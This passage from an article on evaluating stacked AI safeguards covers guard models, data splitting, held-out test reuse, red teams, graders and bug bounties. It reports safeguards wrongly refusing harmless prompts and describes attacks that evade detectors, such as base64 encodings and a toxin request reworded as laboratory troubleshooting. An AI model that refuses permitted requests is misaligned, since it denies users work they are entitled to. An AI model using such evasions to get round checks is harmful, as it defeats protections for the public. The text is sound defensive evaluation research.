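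Llama Guard and WildGuard also seem to have made many of the same mistakes on ordinary requests. As output guards, Llama Guard alone lowered a score for answer quality by 4.1% and WildGuard alone by 6.8%, but the two together lowered it by only 7.4%. Correlated false alarms should limit the combined loss in this way when either guard can block.

Luo and Han then tested three combinations of safeguards on GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. These reduced attack success by 85% to 100%. PromptGuard and WildGuard together wrongly blocked 1.2% of 250 harmless XSTest prompts, while the two larger combinations blocked 7.2% to 8.0%. Neither model refused any of those prompts without the added safeguards. Stacking safeguards therefore does not have to cause the much higher refusal rates seen on Vicuna, although the two studies used different prompts and components.

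Luo and Han chose attacks for their success against unprotected models, so the attacks may have missed weaknesses in the assembled systems. They also selected the best defences at each stage before combining them, which they warn can overlook useful interactions. For instance, a modified prompt may change how an output guard judges the answer.

Stronger models make correlated failures harder to measure. Luo and Han used less capable models because attacks on the most advanced commercial ones almost never succeeded in their early trials. Alotaibi and Ahmed had the same difficulty with Llama-2, where no attack got past the full stack in 300 attempts. By the 3/n rule, that result is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 1% for that attack, and the bound would be looser if repeated attempts at the same behaviour tend to fail together.

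To check in advance whether a comparison of this kind is likely to be informative, Alotaibi and Ahmed suggest two inexpensive runs on the unprotected model, one with the attack and one with harmless prompts. If the attack almost never succeeds, φ will be unstable. If the model already refuses most harmless prompts, the test can't show how many refusals the safeguards add.

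## Keeping data, graders and red teams separate

A final test can reveal a shared blind spot only if its cases and labels come from a different source than the material used to build the safeguards. This means separating people and graders as well as data. The table lists each kind of separation, the cause of shared failure it removes, and what it leaves in place.

| Part | Shared cause it removes | What it leaves |
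|---|---|---|
| Lineage register | Unnoticed reuse of the same examples | Gaps common to every source |
| Near-duplicate removal by meaning | Rewordings of one case on both sides of a split | Different cases from the same authors |
| Splitting by source, author, attack family and date | Habits and formats of particular collections | Kinds of attack that no source contains |
| Closed held-out set | Direct tuning to the test cases | Slow leakage through reported scores |
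| Second red team with a different brief | The first team's ideas and instructions | Attacks that neither team thinks of |
| Final grader that never supplied training labels | Labelling errors copied into the safeguards | Errors that different graders tend to share |
| Human labels on random unflagged traffic | Seeing only what a monitor flagged | Harm that reviewers don't recognise |

### Recording and grouping examples

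A lineage register has one row for each example. The row lists the example's source, author, date and attack family, and any earlier example it was adapted from. It also records who or what labelled the example, under which policy version, and every stage that has used it. Setting a threshold counts as a use, and so does reading a test case to find out why a safeguard failed.

The register has to trace examples back to their origins because splitting datasets by name alone can leave the same request in both the training and test data. For example, *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) trains jailbreak detectors on four public collections and tests them on five others. One of the training collections, JailBreakV-28K, consists of attacks generated from the requests in RedTeam-2K, which is one of the test collections.

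To find rewordings that nobody recorded in the register, a developer can use an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. People then read the pairs of texts whose numbers are closest. A search for matching words would miss most translations and many paraphrases. *Confidently Wrong* (2026), a paper on detecting prompt injection (instructions planted in a model's input to override the developer's), describes an evaluation that removes duplicates across datasets and leaves whole datasets out of training.

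Near-duplicates don't always have to be deleted. Several wordings of one request can be useful in training, as Karne's matched examples were, as long as they all stay on the same side of the split. Embedding models also make mistakes. For example, one might place the toxin question worded as laboratory troubleshooting closer to ordinary chemistry than to the direct version.

### Splitting by source and attack family

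Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, measured how much splitting by source matters, using 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets of attacks and ordinary text. A probe on Llama-3.1-8B had an AUROC of 0.996 under ordinary cross-validation, which mixes the datasets and tests on a random fifth at a time. When Fomin instead left each dataset out of training in turn and tested on it, the AUROC fell to 0.912. Some of this drop may be because the second AUROC pools scores from separately trained probes, whose scales can differ. But accuracy also fell on all six datasets that allowed a direct comparison, by 1 to 25 percentage points.

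Eleven of the datasets were entirely malicious or entirely benign, so the probes could infer a prompt's label from its dataset. A separate classifier could identify the dataset 96.6% of the time. The gap remained on datasets that contained both kinds of prompt. Developers can make the dataset less predictive of the label by collecting harmless cases from every source that supplies harmful ones.

Splitting data by attack family tests whether a detector can recognize kinds of attack it wasn't trained on. Akhi (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3*, generated 5,441 prompts to train and test a detector. On a random split, the detector was right every time, but 70% of the test prompts shared their first 50 characters with a training prompt. On a test set with three kinds of attack absent from training, accuracy fell to 75.5%, compared with the 66% it would have scored by labeling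 every prompt an attack. The detector still caught every new example of two familiar kinds of attack, but only 18% of attacks disguised with encodings such as base64.

Adding 24 examples of two of the withheld kinds of attack to the training data raised performance on a related test from 66.7% to 96.5%. A leak this small could therefore ruin a test of unfamiliar attacks. The effect is probably weaker for attacks that people write, since Akhi's attacks came from templates and closely resembled one another.

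Splitting the data by author matters when a few people wrote most of it, as with Anthropic's crowdworkers. Splitting by date comes closest to what happens after release, because the safeguards are trained on attacks from before a cut-off and tested on later ones. Later attacks often copy earlier ones, though, so a split by date also needs a search for near-duplicates.

### Dividing 10,000 cases

Suppose a developer has 10,000 red-team cases, 1,000 from each of ten sources. According to the register, one source consists of model-written rewordings of another, and the same contractors wrote two more. Each pair has to stay together, which leaves eight groups. The developer could allocate them as follows.

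| Use | Sources | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Crowdworkers; rewordings of the crowdworkers' prompts; in-house red team | 3,000 |
| Classifier training | Contractors' first batch; contractors' second batch; public jailbreaks | 3,000 |
| Grader validation | Outside specialists; conversations that users reported | 2,000 |
| Final test | Second red team; bounty reports received after a cut-off date | 2,000 |

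With a random split in the same proportions, about 400 of the final-test cases would come from the crowdworkers and the rewordings. About 240 of them, or 12% of the test, would have a matching case in one of the training sets. If the safeguards missed 2% of those 240 cases and 20% of the rest of the test, the measured miss rate would be about 18%, so the duplicates alone would lower it by only about two percentage points. The larger problem is that every source would appear in the training data, so the test would not measure how well the safeguards handle unfamiliar sources.

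Each part of the division has to cover every kind of harm in the policy. If only the outside specialists wrote about toxins, this division would leave toxins out of both training and the final test. The developer would then need to commission toxin cases from other authors, because splitting the specialists' cases among the stages would carry the specialists' habits into several of them.

The final test would give a fairly precise miss rate for its two sources but only weak evidence about a third source. Fomin's range of 1 to 25 points shows how much results can vary between sources. To estimate that variation, the developer can retrain the classifier several times, leaving out a different source each time.

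To validate the grader, the developer runs the 2,000 prompts through the model and filter, and people label the answers. If 200 harmful answers get past the filter and the grader misses 40 of them, its estimated miss rate on such answers is 20%, with a 95% interval of about 15% to 26%.

The most debatable choice is to train refusals and classifiers on different cases. This should give them fewer gaps in common, but each learns from 3,000 cases instead of 6,000 and may miss more as a result. The developer can build the pipeline both ways and compare the joint miss rates on cases from a source that neither version has used.

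### An audit for leaks

Test cases can leak when an engineer copies them into a training file, or more slowly when teams keep adjusting the safeguards until the test scores improve. One audit can detect both kinds of leak. Before anyone uses the final test, the developer groups its near-duplicates, randomly picks groups that total 200 cases, and seals those cases. Routine testing uses only the other 1,800. Because the choice is random, the two portions should be about equally difficult.

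Suppose the safeguards later miss 90 of the 1,800 routine cases (5%) and 24 of the 200 sealed ones (12%). A gap this large would occur by chance in fewer than one in a thousand audits, so the routine cases have probably influenced the safeguards. The developer can then search the training files for exact copies, shared origins and close matches in meaning. If the search finds nothing, tuning to the scores becomes the more likely explanation.

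The audit can't detect the safeguards' familiarity with a whole source of cases. If the classifier team had hired the same red teamers, the safeguards would do unusually well on both portions, and only cases from a new source would reveal the problem.

### Why a held-out set wears out

A held-out set can stop giving accurate scores even if nobody who builds the safeguards ever reads it. In *The reusable holdout*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) demonstrated this with 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out examples. Each example had 10,000 random attributes and a random label, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. A simulated analyst picked attributes that correlated with the labels in the training set, then kept those that correlated in the same direction in the held-out set. A classifier using 500 attributes selected this way scored 63% on the held-out set.

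The held-out set had helped choose the attributes, so it could no longer give an unbiased score. Developers risk the same error when they test several versions of a filter on the same data and keep the best one. They could collect fresh data for every decision, but they would then need data in proportion to the number of decisions, as Dwork, Feldman and colleagues explain in *Guilt Free Data Reuse*.

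Their alternative is an algorithm called Thresholdout, which controls access to the held-out set. It compares a score on the training data with the same score on the held-out data. If the two differ by less than a randomly varied threshold, it reports the training score. Otherwise, it reports the held-out score with noise added. The analyst learns very little about any individual held-out case, which makes it hard to fit the classifier to those cases. In the random-label experiment, Thresholdout prevented the false result.

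Thresholdout stops answering once its fixed budget is used up, as described in the companion paper, *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015). It can confirm an enormous number of accurate training scores, but the number of misleading ones it can correct grows only with the square of the held-out set's size, a limit *The Generic Holdout* (2018) also points out.

The method is awkward for safety testing because it assumes that the training and held-out data are random parts of one dataset. If a developer has split the data by source, the two scores will often differ, and each difference uses up some of the budget. Rare failures are also difficult to measure with a threshold like the 0.04 used in the random-label experiment, which is too coarse to tell a miss rate of 1% from one of 4%.

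Reusing a test set has often done less harm in practice than it could in theory. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) cites an analysis of more than 100 Kaggle machine-learning competitions that found little evidence of severe overfitting. One explanation is that competitors respond mainly to clear improvements on the best score so far, so they learn little about the test set.

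Allouah and Duchi found that this protection weakens when a benchmark reports many scores, because a model can be the best in many different ways. They simulated attacks on four language-model benchmarks, with up to 32,768 submissions each. When the attacker saw only new records in the overall score, the final entry came first on the reused test set but not on held-out data in 49% of trials. The rate was 95% when the attacker saw the separate task scores of every entry that no earlier entry had beaten on every task.

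These were deliberate attacks, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often the problem arises in ordinary development. Still, safety evaluations often report separate scores for each kind of harm, language and attack. Teams that tune safeguards can get these separate scores from development data and only an overall result from the final test.

### Budgeting and retiring test sets

A developer can account for reuse of a test set by requiring stronger evidence the more the set has been used. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called REUSE, which compares each proposed version of a system with the current one on a fixed test set. The method reveals only whether it accepts the change, and it divides a fixed allowance for error among all the decisions that could arise.

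Suppose a developer accepts a 5% chance of ever approving a false improvement and tests one new filter per round. The developer allots half of that 5% to these decisions and half to estimating the total gain. In the first round, a new filter that catches every harmful case the current one does must also catch at least 8 more. In the tenth round, after three accepted changes, such a filter must catch at least 23 more. If the current filter misses only 20 test cases by then, no replacement can pass on this test set.

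Sun and colleagues tested REUSE on a system that classified types of forest cover, with a language model proposing changes over 200 rounds. Up to 20.7% of the changes accepted by other methods were not real improvements, compared with none under REUSE. The final systems under REUSE performed about as well as the best alternatives. REUSE's guarantee applies to new cases drawn from the same population as the test set, so it does not cover new kinds of attack.

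Developers can decide in advance how many times they will use a final test and log each use in the register. They should retire cases early if the cases become public, someone studies them to repair a safeguard, or the sealed portion gives clearly worse results. In the 10,000-case example, replacing 500 of the 2,000 test cases every three months would leave enough overlap to compare successive versions. The retired cases can go into training and into a separate test of whether old failures have returned.

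### A second red team and a separate grader

A second red team adds most when it starts from different ideas. It should have a different brief and different people, who have not seen the first team's log. If the first team tried to make the model say something shocking, the second could ask chemists to seek dangerous help in the language they use at work. They would be more likely to phrase a question about a toxin as a laboratory problem. People should judge which attempts succeed, rather than the first team's grader, which might discard the failures that the second team was hired to find.

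The overlap between the two teams' findings gives a rough estimate of how many failures both have missed, just as ecologists estimate animal populations from repeated captures. Suppose one team finds 60 kinds of failure, the other finds 50, and 30 are on both lists. If the teams searched independently, the estimated total would be 60 × 50 / 30 = 100, of which they have found 80. Both teams probably find the easiest failures first, so the true total is likely higher.

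The final grader should be one that did not label training data, select red-team cases or reward a model during training. If it did any of these, the safeguards may have learned its mistakes. Using models from several companies, as Choi and colleagues did for their labels, helps only partly because such models still share many errors, so people also need to label a sample of the final answers.

### Sampling unflagged traffic

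In the earlier example, a monitor reads a million conversations and leaves about 989,000 unflagged. Only 400 of those are harmful, too few for a small random sample to find reliably, but the developer can sample more heavily where harm is more likely. Suppose 20,000 of the unflagged conversations concern chemistry, biology or computer security, and 300 of these are harmful. A random sample of 1,000 from this group would contain about 15 harmful conversations. With 15 found, the developer would estimate 300 in the whole group, with a 95% interval of about 170 to 490.

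The other 969,000 conversations need a random sample too, because the method used to sort conversations by topic may have its own blind spots. If reviewers read 1,000 of these and found nothing harmful, the group could still contain up to about 2,900 harmful conversations. A small audit can therefore expose a serious problem in a known area of risk but gives little reassurance about everything else.

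Reviewers should not see the monitor's verdicts, and their sample should include some flagged conversations so that they don't assume every conversation is harmless. Reading random conversations intrudes on users' privacy, which is a reason to remove identifying details first and keep the sample no larger than necessary.

### Outside testing and bug bounties

The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* (2025) recommends that third parties gather evidence about safeguards or assess the developer's own evidence. It also advises developers to reassess safeguards regularly, because new jailbreaks can weaken them after release.

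Government testers now work with some developers before and after release. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes giving both agencies access to its systems at various stages of development. The AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI also provided non-public tools and details of their safeguards. This access lets outside testers attempt stronger attacks.

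GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* recommends that developers report results on shared benchmarks and explain how they reassess safeguards after new findings. It also notes that current evaluations focus on safeguards in the model and do not cover the whole system, including monitoring after release. Shared benchmarks make companies easier to compare, but the test cases can end up in every company's training data, so developers also need private tests.

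Bug bounties, which pay outsiders to report failures, bring in people the developer did not choose. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre and the AI Security Institute broadly welcomed new programmes from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*. The two agencies have also suggested best-practice principles for such programmes, according to Professional Security. However, Piao, Li and Woods, in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, found that 36% of 264 AI vendors had no established disclosure policy for outside reports.

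Bug bounty rules can also create gaps. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* criticises an OpenAI requirement that reported failures be reproducible at least half the time. An attack that works one time in ten would not qualify, but someone who tried it 20 times independently would have an 88% chance of succeeding at least once.

### Training on known failures

The main objection to held-out data is that it leaves users exposed. If a developer knows that an attack works but keeps it out of training to preserve a clean test, people may be harmed.

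A developer can keep test data separate and still train on known failures. A held-out case becomes a known failure only when the safeguards miss it. The developer can then move that case and its near-duplicates into training, and have other authors write new cases of the same kind for the next test.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical developer that collects jailbreaks from its classifiers, a bounty programme and the internet. The developer adds them to the training data for both the assistant and the classifiers, and updates these models every 24 hours. The red team keeps looking for new attacks after release. To test these updates, the developer can make several variations of a new jailbreak and give each one to a different red teamer.

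After a serious attack, the developer should repair both safeguards quickly, even though this means training them on the same examples. Testing them on fresh cases then shows how well the repair generalizes. If the safeguards miss 5% of the cases they trained on but 35 of 100 fresh ones, the developer should report a miss rate of 35% for this kind of attack, with a 95% interval of about 26% to 45%.

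Fresh cases can be inexpensive. Anthropic's 2022 crowdworkers earned at least $1.50 per attack on average, so 2,000 similar attacks might cost about $3,000 in pay. Specialists would charge far more, and labelling and engineering would cost extra.

Holding out data still leaves less for training, so the safeguards in the example learn from only 6,000 of the 10,000 cases. After the final test, the developer could train the release version on all 10,000. But the earlier scores would then describe a different version, so the release version would need its own check on a small set of new cases.

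### Causes that separation leaves in place

Separate data helps little if the same policy text determines every label, because any gap in the policy then affects every stage. To find such gaps, specialists could judge some cases by what the answer would enable someone to do, without first reading the policy. Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* mentions in-depth testing with outside experts on a variety of policy topics, which could reveal such gaps if the experts are free to question the policy.

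Shared base models are harder to deal with. The protected model, the guard and the grader may descend from the same base model or have been trained on much the same web text. They can then make the same mistake on a request, whatever examples the developer later trains them on. A register can record known ancestry, but developers rarely know everything that went into another company's model.

Separation also doesn't help with requests that are hard for almost any check. Those require better training data, such as matched wordings, or a different kind of check, such as hand-written rules.
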